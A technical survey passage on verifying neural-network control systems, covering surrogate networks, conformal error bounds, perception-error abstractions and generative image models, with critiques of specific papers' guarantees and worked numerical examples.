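A surrogate that predicts states gives a reachable set, which the engineer can check against many requirements. Hashemi and colleagues train a network that maps an initial state to all later states at once. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, the network has 1,200 outputs. The verifier NNV computes a set guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, and the researchers add the error bound to this set once. A surrogate that predicted one step at a time would feed its errors into the next prediction, so the analysis would have to carry them forward.

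Rare large errors determine the bound, so Hashemi and colleagues train the network to reduce a high quantile of its error instead of the average squared error. They also penalise its Lipschitz constant, because a steep network gives a loose reachable set. For the quadcopter, they aimed for a probability of 99.99 per cent and used 20,000 calibration runs. They calculate that an earlier method with a separate bound for each output would have needed at least 24 million runs. Training took about two hours, and the reachability analysis took 160 seconds. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the enlarged set.

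Three further tests increased the noise after calibration. The method allows for a shift in distribution by calibrating at a higher level than it guarantees. For example, it calibrates at 95 per cent to guarantee 80 per cent under a shift of up to 0.15 in total variation distance. The table shows how often the error bound held after the shift, with and without this allowance.

| System | Guarantee | Measured shift | Held, with allowance | Held, without |
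|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.145 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.240 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, time reversed | 77% | 0.209 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, the error bound missed its target every time. All the runs in both quadcopter tests still stayed inside the enlarged sets, because slack in the reachability analysis made up for the inadequate bound. The oscillator's set had little slack, and without the allowance it contained only 56.5 per cent of runs.

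Measuring each shift took 300,000 runs under the original conditions and another 300,000 under the new ones. An engineer with that many runs from the real system could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the allowance.

### Replacing an image-based controller

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, keep the plant's equations and replace only the controller. The original controller receives a camera image and a velocity. The substitutes receive the exact state and have two layers of 20 neurons, which is small enough for the reachability tool POLAR. Training them requires images labelled with the true state, which an engineer could collect in a test facility with extra position sensors. The researchers assume that a given state always produces the same image, but they don't need a formula for the camera.

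They bound the substitute's error in two ways. For the trajectory error, they start both closed loops in the same state and record the largest distance between their states at any step. Because this distance already includes the effect of earlier errors on later states, they add the bound to the substitute's reachable set at each step but compute the next step from the set without the bound.

The action error is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. A wrong command changes the next state and, through it, all later states and commands. The analysis therefore has to widen the range of commands at every step and compute the next set from the widened range. Suppose a command error of size γ shifts the next state by γ, and the loop multiplies distances by λ at each step. The total shift after T steps can reach

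γ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹).

Over 30 steps this is 9.6γ for λ = 0.9 and 164γ for λ = 1.1. Adding γ just once at the end would be unsound in both cases.

The states in which the two controllers are compared also matter. The formal definition in *Bridging Dimensions* compares the original controller's command in the original system's state with the substitute's command in the substitute system's state. Suppose the substitute commands −x, and an earlier error, amplified by the plant, has brought the original system to x = 1 while the substitute system is at x = 0. If the original controller commands 0 at x = 1, the two commands are equal and the current error is zero by this definition. But POLAR tracks how the command depends on the state, so at x = 1 its analysis would use a command near −1. The paper's algorithm avoids the problem by comparing both controllers in the original system's state,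 as POLAR's analysis requires. Either comparison would work if the analysis used a plain interval for the commands.

The researchers tested both measures on an inverted pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pole balanced on a cart. They divided each initial set into small cells and asked whether every run from a cell ends in the goal. A cell counted as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal. The baseline applied conformal prediction directly to the original system. The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method certified.

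| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6 | 46.9 | 67.0 |
| Trajectory error, one substitute | 46.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Trajectory error, several substitutes | 79.4 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Action error, one substitute | 6.0 | 10.5 | 65.5 |
| Action error, several substitutes | 40.5 | 26.6 | 72.4 |

The action error gave its worst results on the pendulum and the car, which ran for 30 and 60 steps. The two measures gave similar results on the cart, which ran for only 20 steps. Using several substitutes, each for its own part of the initial set, improved results most for the action error, because a single small network could not closely match the original's commands. In every test, at least 96 per cent of the certified cells were truly safe.

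The researchers also tested the assumption about the camera by adding random errors to the state before generating each image. When these errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of safe pendulum cells certified with the trajectory error fell from 79.4 to 52.7 per cent. None of the certified cells was unsafe.

### One random run or the whole reachable set

*Bridging Dimensions* states in its first theorem that the enlarged set contains the original system's whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − α. The proof does not support this. It correctly bounds the error for one random initial state, but then assumes without argument that the bound holds with the same probability for the set of all trajectories.

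The one-neuron loop is a counterexample to the theorem. Its reachable set after one step is [−1, 0.5], but the enlarged set computed from the line is [−0.994, 0.744], which doesn't contain −1. Including −1 would take an error bound of 0.125, but the errors on random runs are below 0.125 with probability 1. So however many runs the engineer records, a finite bound almost surely gives a set that misses part of the reachable set. According to the theorem, the enlarged set contains the whole reachable set with probability at least 0.95, but the true probability is 0. The claim about one random run still holds.

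The theorem for the action error has the same gap. The theorems for several substitutes have another, because their proof shows at most that some region's set contains its trajectories, but the conclusion requires this of every region. The guarantee for a single random run needs no correction for this, because the run starts in only one region. But the pendulum's initial set has 64 regions with separate error bounds. If one run starts in each, the guaranteed probability that all 64 stay inside their sets is only about 4 per cent.

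Each of those bounds is the 58th smallest of 60 errors. The true coverage of such a bound follows a Beta distribution, so it would fall below 90 per cent for about 5 per cent of the bounds, or about three of the 64 regions.

Geng and colleagues also state that setting α to 5 per cent makes at least 95 per cent of the certified cells truly safe. This doesn't follow either, because errors above the bound can affect 5 per cent of the whole initial set, and all of these cases could lie in the certified part. On the pendulum, the best method certified roughly 29 per cent of the initial set, so more than one in six of the certified starts could be unsafe. With the action error and one substitute, the certified part was about 2 per cent of the initial set, so the argument gives no guarantee for it. The measured results were far better than these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

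Two of the five researchers later co-wrote *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) and an extended version (Geng and colleagues). Both papers state and prove their guarantees for one random run, which is also the guarantee that the evidence in *Bridging Dimensions* supports.

A claim about the whole reachable set would need more than random runs, such as an exhaustive comparison of the two controllers. *Bridging Dimensions* suggests that solvers for logical constraints might eventually perform this comparison. For a controller that reads images, the solver would also need a model of the camera, which the method was designed to avoid needing.

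### How simple the substitute should be

Slack in the analysis and the surrogate's error both widen the final set. A simpler surrogate usually reduces the slack but increases the error. In the one-neuron loop, replacing the controller with a line gives an upper end of 0.744. Keeping the original controller makes the error zero, but interval arithmetic then gives an upper end of 1, so the line gives the better result. With linear bounds, the original controller gives exactly 0.5, and the line is no longer worth using. How simple the surrogate should be therefore depends on the verification tool.

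Geng and colleagues build this compromise into training by trying to lower both the substitute's imitation error and its Lipschitz constant. The algorithm changes the weights in a way that improves both if possible. Otherwise, it reduces the imitation error by moving the weights only in directions that leave the Lipschitz constant roughly unchanged.

If the simulated runs succeed but verification fails, the next step depends on the cause. If the reachable set is too loose, reducing the Lipschitz constant can tighten it but may increase the error. If the error bound is too large, the algorithm splits the region and trains a more accurate substitute for each part. Each network stays small, but every new region needs its own calibration runs.

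The algorithm keeps retraining until the error bound falls below a threshold, so the engineer should compute the final bound from a new set of runs drawn after the last retraining, even if that bound is larger.

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, controllers with more neurons reproduced expert trajectories more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed reachable sets were larger. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

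### Certified tracking of sampled plans

The same paper describes SaGe-MP, a design that needs no error bound for the large network. That network is a generative planner, such as a diffusion model or a vision-language model, and can have millions of parameters. SaGe-MP uses it only to propose a plan, which is a fixed list of states for the robot to pass through. A small network, the tracking controller, then steers the robot along the plan using the differences between the robot's state and the next few points. Two layers of eight neurons were enough for this controller in most of the tests.

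Fixing the plan removes the planner from the loop. The verifier joins all 100 steps of the tracking controller and the plant into one function, then uses bound propagation to cover every initial state in a box and every disturbance within known limits. If the computed sets avoid the obstacles and end in the goal, the plan goes into a library. When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

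In SaGe-MP, the verified controller steers the robot, so the safety claim involves no probability, however badly the planner behaves, but the robot might not do what the planner proposed. In *Bridging Dimensions*, the image-based controller still runs the system, so the proof for its substitute needs an error bound.

Probability enters only in how closely the robot imitates the planner. Suppose each sampled plan has a probability p of being close enough to the one the planner will propose. If the proposed plan and its close neighbours can all pass verification, the library contains a close match with probability at least 1 − α after

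ln(1/α)/p

samples. For p = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is 30 plans. If p is really much smaller, the robot will imitate the planner less well, but it will still be safe.

The researchers sampled 126 plans from a diffusion model for a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. Executing the plans directly was safe in 78.5 per cent of cases, and following them with the tracking controller was safe in 94.4 per cent. When the tracking controller followed unverified plans from a vision-language model for a wheeled robot, it was safe in only 16 per cent of 50 trials. Under the modelled dynamics, verified plans are safe from every state in the initial box.

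Verification is too slow to run while the robot waits. Verifying one plan for a quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes. But checking a library of stored sets against new obstacle positions took 0.12 seconds, so the robot can quickly discard plans that a moved obstacle has made unsafe.

SaGe-MP assumes that the tracking controller knows the robot's state, whereas the controllers in *Bridging Dimensions* work from images. SaGe-MP also needs a model of the robot's dynamics. In some tests that model was a network trained on simulated motion, in which case the proof covers the robot only if the disturbance limits include the model's error.

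## Verifying camera-based controllers through a model of perception error

SaGe-MP's tracking controller needs to know the robot's state, but many robots have to estimate it from camera images. The loop then has two extra parts. A camera s turns the state x and the surroundings e, such as the light and the road surface, into an image. A perception network h turns the image into an estimate, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The controller g acts on that estimate, so

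x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e)))).

The perception network is large, but engineers know its weights and can at least try to bound its output. However, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models the range of real images a system may encounter. Bounding each pixel separately doesn't help much, because a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel (Estornell, Jung and Everett, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, 2025). Bounds wide enough to allow for that would also admit images that have nothing to do with the scene.

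One way to avoid the problem is to model the estimates instead of the images. A perception abstraction M assigns to each state a set of estimates that the camera and its network may produce there. If the real estimate always lies in M(x, e), a proof that the loop with M is safe also covers the real loop. The set must be large enough to contain the real estimates but small enough for the proof to succeed. "Bridging Dimensions" replaced the camera, perception and controller with one small network, whereas a perception abstraction leaves the controller in place.

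### Deriving the allowed error from the safety requirement

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, start from the requirement and compute how wrong the estimates may be. They assume that the loop would be safe with perfect perception, and that an invariant shows this. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step. They divide the states into cells and build the abstraction separately for each one:

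1. Run the perception network on images from the cell and fit a linear formula that predicts its estimate from the true value. This captures any systematic bias.
2. Compute the smallest distance, over all states in the cell, between the predicted estimate and an estimate that would break the invariant.
3. Allow every estimate within that distance of the prediction.

An optimiser solves the second step. Hsieh and colleagues subtract its stated error from the result, so the allowed radius is never too large.

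In the one-neuron loop, suppose the controller receives an unbiased estimate z of x, so x⁺ = x − ReLU(z)/2. Let the invariant be that the distance from zero never grows. When x is positive, the invariant fails only if z exceeds 4x, so the allowed error is 3x. When x is negative, it fails as soon as z is positive, so the allowed error is |x|. The radius is therefore 1.5 for the cell [0.5, 1], 0.5 for [−1, −0.5], and zero for any cell that contains zero.

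Hsieh and colleagues also insert the abstraction into the C code of the controller and the plant model. They check the result with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs against stated conditions. This catches differences between the mathematics and the code, such as the code's use of a function that computes an angle without dividing by zero.

None of these checks shows that the real estimates lie in the allowed sets. Hsieh and colleagues use test images to measure, for each cell, the share of estimates that do.

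The first test uses a simulated electric car in a lane four metres wide. The images show roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The cells cover offsets of up to 1.2 metres and heading errors of up to 15 degrees. With 160 cells, conformity was above 90 per cent in several cells but close to zero in a band through the centre. Coarser divisions into 40 and 80 cells did worse, because the worst state in a cell sets the radius for the whole cell. Conformity rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

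The second test uses a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, with 22.8 centimetres to spare on each side. Its images come from five kinds of field, and the results show the same pattern, including the band of low conformity.

The band has the same cause as the zero radius in the one-neuron loop. The invariant requires that the tracking error never grow, so when the error is already zero, only a perfect estimate is acceptable. In these tests the tracking error combines offset and heading, so it is zero at the centre of the lane and also when the car is off-centre and heading back at a particular angle.

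With this definition of tracking error and the paper's settings, a car 2.1 metres from the centre, and therefore outside its lane, has a tracking error of zero if it points back towards the centre at about 19 degrees. Proving that the tracking error never grows therefore does not prove that the car stays in its lane. The proof also needs a limit on the car's offset from the centre.

### What 90 per cent conformity leaves of the proof

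The proof covers a run only up to the first estimate outside its allowed set. The car's controller acts ten times a second, so a five-second drive uses 50 estimates. If each estimate has a 90 per cent chance of falling within its allowed set, independently of the others, all 50 do so on only 0.5 per cent of drives. Real estimates are not independent, because the light and the road stay much the same during a drive, so the true figure could be far higher, and it can't be calculated from the share for single images alone.

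An estimate outside the set may still be safe, because the radius allows for the worst state in the cell and the worst direction of error. In the one-neuron loop, for example, if the state is negative and the estimate is far too low, the controller still outputs zero, as it would with the correct estimate. Hsieh and colleagues warn that the measured share isn't the probability that the system is safe, since their test images may be distributed differently from those in real use.

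An engineer could test whole runs to bound the probability that a run conforms throughout. If every estimate conforms on 59 independent runs, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of future runs under the same conditions will conform throughout. With the published abstractions, such a test would probably fail at once, because the controller steers the car toward the centre of the lane, where conformity is close to zero.

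Hsieh and colleagues say that failing to prove safety near the centre matters less, because the car is well placed there. They also note that a controller with limited precision can still converge to a neighbourhood of its target. The invariant could allow for this. If the one-neuron loop has to satisfy |x⁺| ≤ max(|x|, 0.25), a small |x| may grow to 0.25. An estimate error of up to 0.25 is then acceptable from every state, including zero, and the loop still stays within [−1, 1].

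### Measuring the error first

Waite and colleagues work in the opposite direction, first bounding the perception error from recorded runs and then checking whether the loop is safe with errors of that size. Their bounds vary with the state, because an image may be harder to read in some places than in others.

For example, suppose the sensor in the one-neuron loop can be wrong by up to 0.6 at states below 0.5, but only by up to 0.1 at higher ones. A single error bound of 0.6 would allow x⁺ to reach 0.8, above the safety limit of 0.7. With separate bounds, states above 0.5 lead to at most 0.55. The controller never raises the state, so states below 0.5 stay below 0.5, and the loop is safe.

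For each region, Waite and colleagues score every run by its largest perception error while the state is in that region, then use conformal prediction to turn the scores into a bound on the error. They divide the permitted error rate α equally among the regions, while Geng and colleagues choose the split by optimisation.

The regions are boxes, and a genetic algorithm places the cuts between them. In the later paper, it starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining the cuts of two survivors and moving some of them at random. A good set of cuts gives tight limits in the regions that the system visits often, and also early in the run, because an early error affects every later step. With the mountain-car settings, a state at step 20 counts 12 per cent as much as one at the start.

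The reachability tool Verisig then propagates the states and adds each region's error interval to the estimate. If the computed set crosses a boundary between regions, Verisig has to follow a separate branch for each region, and the branches can split again at later steps. Waite and colleagues delete a branch when its box lies inside another branch's box. With seven regions, this cut the average time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without increasing the largest set.

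That isn't enough for systems that branch heavily, so Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches. When the analysis exceeds the limit, they group branches whose boxes have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set. The result is still sound but looser.

### Results on the mountain car and the racing car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a weak car must drive back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. A network estimates the car's position from a blurred image, while the controller receives the exact speed. Waite and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that varies the error limit with the time step. The table shows the largest width of the computed set over 90 steps.

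| Error limits | Largest width | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
| Three regions of equal width | 0.406 | 4,167 |
| Three regions, genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| Seven regions of equal width | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Seven regions, genetic algorithm | 0.115 | 5,249 |
| Limits by time step | 0.225 | 1,044 |

Where the regions were divided therefore mattered as much as how many there were. Three well-chosen regions gave the same width as seven equal ones in about a fifth of the time.

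The comparison with limits by time step depends on how well the engineer tunes those limits. Waite and colleagues tuned them with 100 runs. Geng and colleagues used 200, which reduced that method's largest width to 0.177 and the advantage of seven regions from 49 to 35 per cent. The analysis took 256 hours with regions and 48 with limits by time step. These figures are probably totals over the 200 pieces of the initial interval, which ran in parallel. Letting the optimiser distribute α made almost no difference with seven regions.

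The widths in the table are for starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the recorded runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, so the 95 per cent guarantee may not hold for the narrower range. If the limits fail on 5 per cent of all runs, every failure could come from the middle fifth of the starting positions, where the failure rate would then be 25 per cent. Waite and colleagues also computed the sets for the whole interval with their best method, and the 95 per cent guarantee applies directly to those sets.

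The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner instead of a camera. Geng and colleagues divided its positions into nine regions. The computed sets covered 2.456 square metres in total, compared with 2.469 for the best limits by time step. The guaranteed distance from the walls was 20.95 centimetres, compared with 19.82. The analysis took 212.5 hours instead of 195.5. The gain was much smaller than on the mountain car, partly because most of the branching comes from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right.

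The maximum number of branches had a larger effect.

| Maximum branches | Hours | Distance from walls (cm) | Total area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Using more than 100 branches took more computation but did not improve the distance from the walls. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, and most of the merging happens later. An engineer who only needs to rule out a collision could therefore stop at 100 branches.

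Both papers chose the regions on one set of runs and computed the final limits on another. For the racing car, each set had 1,000 runs, and another 2,000 were used for testing. A smaller source of bias remains because Geng and colleagues calibrated 12 configurations for each system and highlighted those with the smallest sets, which favours configurations whose limits happened to come out low. An engineer who chooses a configuration this way should recalibrate it on fresh runs.

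### Modelling how often each error occurs

An error limit treats every error below it as equally possible at every step, even if large errors are rare. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model perception error with probabilities instead. They divide the states into small tiles, record many estimates in each tile and count how often each range of estimates occurs. They then use the counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each range.

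The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. The model checker PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those intervals. With confidence 1 − α over the recorded data, a random run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

In a simple test, an agent has to reach a target without hitting two walls, using noisy estimates of the target's position. PRISM guaranteed success with probability 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a closer start. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, so the guarantee was quite loose. On a version of the mountain car, Peper and colleagues report a guarantee of 0.9991, but only from two states where the car is near the top, moving fast, and about three or four steps from the goal.

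The model also assumes that each error depends only on the current state. Suppose the car crashes only after five large errors in a row, and one image in ten produces a large error. If the errors are independent, any five consecutive images have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. If the large errors all come from fog that lasts all day, the car crashes on every foggy day. Conformal limits based on whole runs allow for such dependence, because a foggy run counts as one bad run.

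The confidence level needs a correction too. The published algorithm divides the permitted error α among the possible estimates in each tile but not among the tiles. The mountain-car model has 1,008 tiles, so for 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, the union bound requires a permitted error of 0.05/1,008 per tile, which makes the intervals wider. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the sample. With 100 images and 11 possible ranges of estimates, a range that never occurred could have a probability of almost 6 per cent, even before the correction for the number of tiles.

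The method is distinctive in checking whether the model still applies in a new environment. Peper and colleagues record new runs there and use Bayes' theorem to calculate, for each tile, the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. The median probability over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment, and zero in each of ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates.

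These cases were easy because the added error was at least 2.45 units, more than the target's radius of 2, and the success rate had fallen to about 50 per cent or less. The test left out smaller shifts because their success rates did not clearly contradict PRISM's result.

The median is a reasonable warning signal, but it can't serve as the confidence in the paper's theorem, which requires the intervals to hold in every tile. The calculation treats tiles as independent, so the probability that all the intervals hold is the product of the individual values. If the new runs visit 100 tiles and the median is 0.78, at least 50 tiles have a value of 0.78 or less, so the product is at most about four in a million. The smallest value, which Peper and colleagues call the conservative choice, is still too high, because the product can't exceed it.

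### Generating the camera's images

Another approach is to train a network to imitate the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) train a generator that produces an image from the state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, which represent differences between images taken in the same state. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network whose inputs are the state and the latent variables, so a verifier for state-based controllers can analyse it.

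Katz and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, and proved that it stays on the runway from a large region of initial states. The proof covers every image the generator can produce for the allowed latent values, but not real images that it can't produce, such as one with an unfamiliar shadow. The researchers measured how well two generators covered the real images, which helps in choosing between them but doesn't extend the proof to the images they miss.

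A violation found with generated images, like one found with any surrogate, is a witness only once the engineer reproduces it with the camera, or at least with the simulator that supplied the training images.

Later papers differ on whether to keep the latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes them, so each state has one image and the verifier has fewer inputs to bound. The training gives more weight to the important parts of the image and encourages the controller to act on a generated image as it would on the real one. But a model with one image per state can't represent a change in lighting while the state stays the same.

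*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the latent variables. The method divides the initial set into cells and first simulates many combinations of initial states and latent values in each. In the experiments, this simple sampling found most of the failing trajectories. The remaining cells then go through forward analysis, further splitting, joint analysis of several steps, and backward analysis.

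### Bounding pixels from the geometry of the scene

Estornell and colleagues assume that the scene consists of known objects that move in known ways, such as a sliding cart and a rotating pole. In such a scene, a few positions and angles determine all 30,000 numbers in a three-colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. They use neither statistics nor trained generators.

The method first handles each object separately. An existing tool, DeepG, bounds the value of every pixel by linear functions of the object's position and angle. DeepG fits these functions to sampled positions and then refines them until they hold over the whole range, so the samples don't weaken the guarantee. A second set of bounds describes how far the object covers each pixel. The method then combines the objects into one image, with nearer objects hiding those behind them. It uses CROWN to propagate the bounds through this step,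 the controller and the plant.

Estornell and colleagues tested three simulated systems: a pole on a cart, a pendulum and an arm with two links. At the highest resolution, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The sets grew looser over time, especially for the arm with high-resolution images. Part of the looseness probably arises because the published algorithm passes the plant separate ranges of states and commands, which loses the link between them, as interval arithmetic did in the one-neuron loop.

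The result is a deterministic proof, but it applies to a rendered scene. Real driving involves reflections, dirt on the lens and objects that nobody listed in advance. Estornell and colleagues say their approach suits controllers trained in simulation and needs further guarantees before it can apply to the real world.

### When the weather or the light changes

| Method | Assumption about the scene | Effect of new weather or light |
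|---|---|---|
| Allowed error from an invariant | None for the proof, but real estimates must conform | The proof stands, but conformity may fall |
| Conformal limits by region | Future runs have the same mix of conditions as recorded ones | The stated probability may be wrong |
| Interval model | Errors have stable frequencies in each tile | The old guarantee may fail, but new runs can reveal the change |
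| Image generator | The generator can produce every relevant image | The proof may not cover the new images |
| Geometric pixel bounds | Known objects move in known ways | The proof covers only the changes in the model |

Hsieh and colleagues' method is the easiest to update because the allowed errors remain valid in any weather, so the engineer only has to measure conformity on new images. If fog makes the network underestimate every distance, refitting the linear formula may restore some of the conformity, but the engineer then has to recompute the radii.

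When conditions change, a generator has to be retrained on new images, and the engineer then has to repeat the proof. The geometric method could treat a uniform change in brightness or contrast as an extra uncertain parameter, since DeepG's transformations already allow for both. Estornell and colleagues tested only movement, however. Rain and moving shadows would need separate models.

Even in familiar weather, a statistical guarantee for a mixture of conditions may not hold in each one. Suppose a tenth of the recorded runs took place at dawn, and the error limits hold on 96 per cent of all the runs. If all the failures happened at dawn, the limits would fail on 40 per cent of the dawn runs. A car that drives mostly at dawn would then be far less safe than the overall figure suggests. To prevent this, the engineer can calibrate the limits separately for each condition and use the largest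 one for each region. The guarantee then holds in every condition tested, and the car doesn't have to recognise which one it is in.
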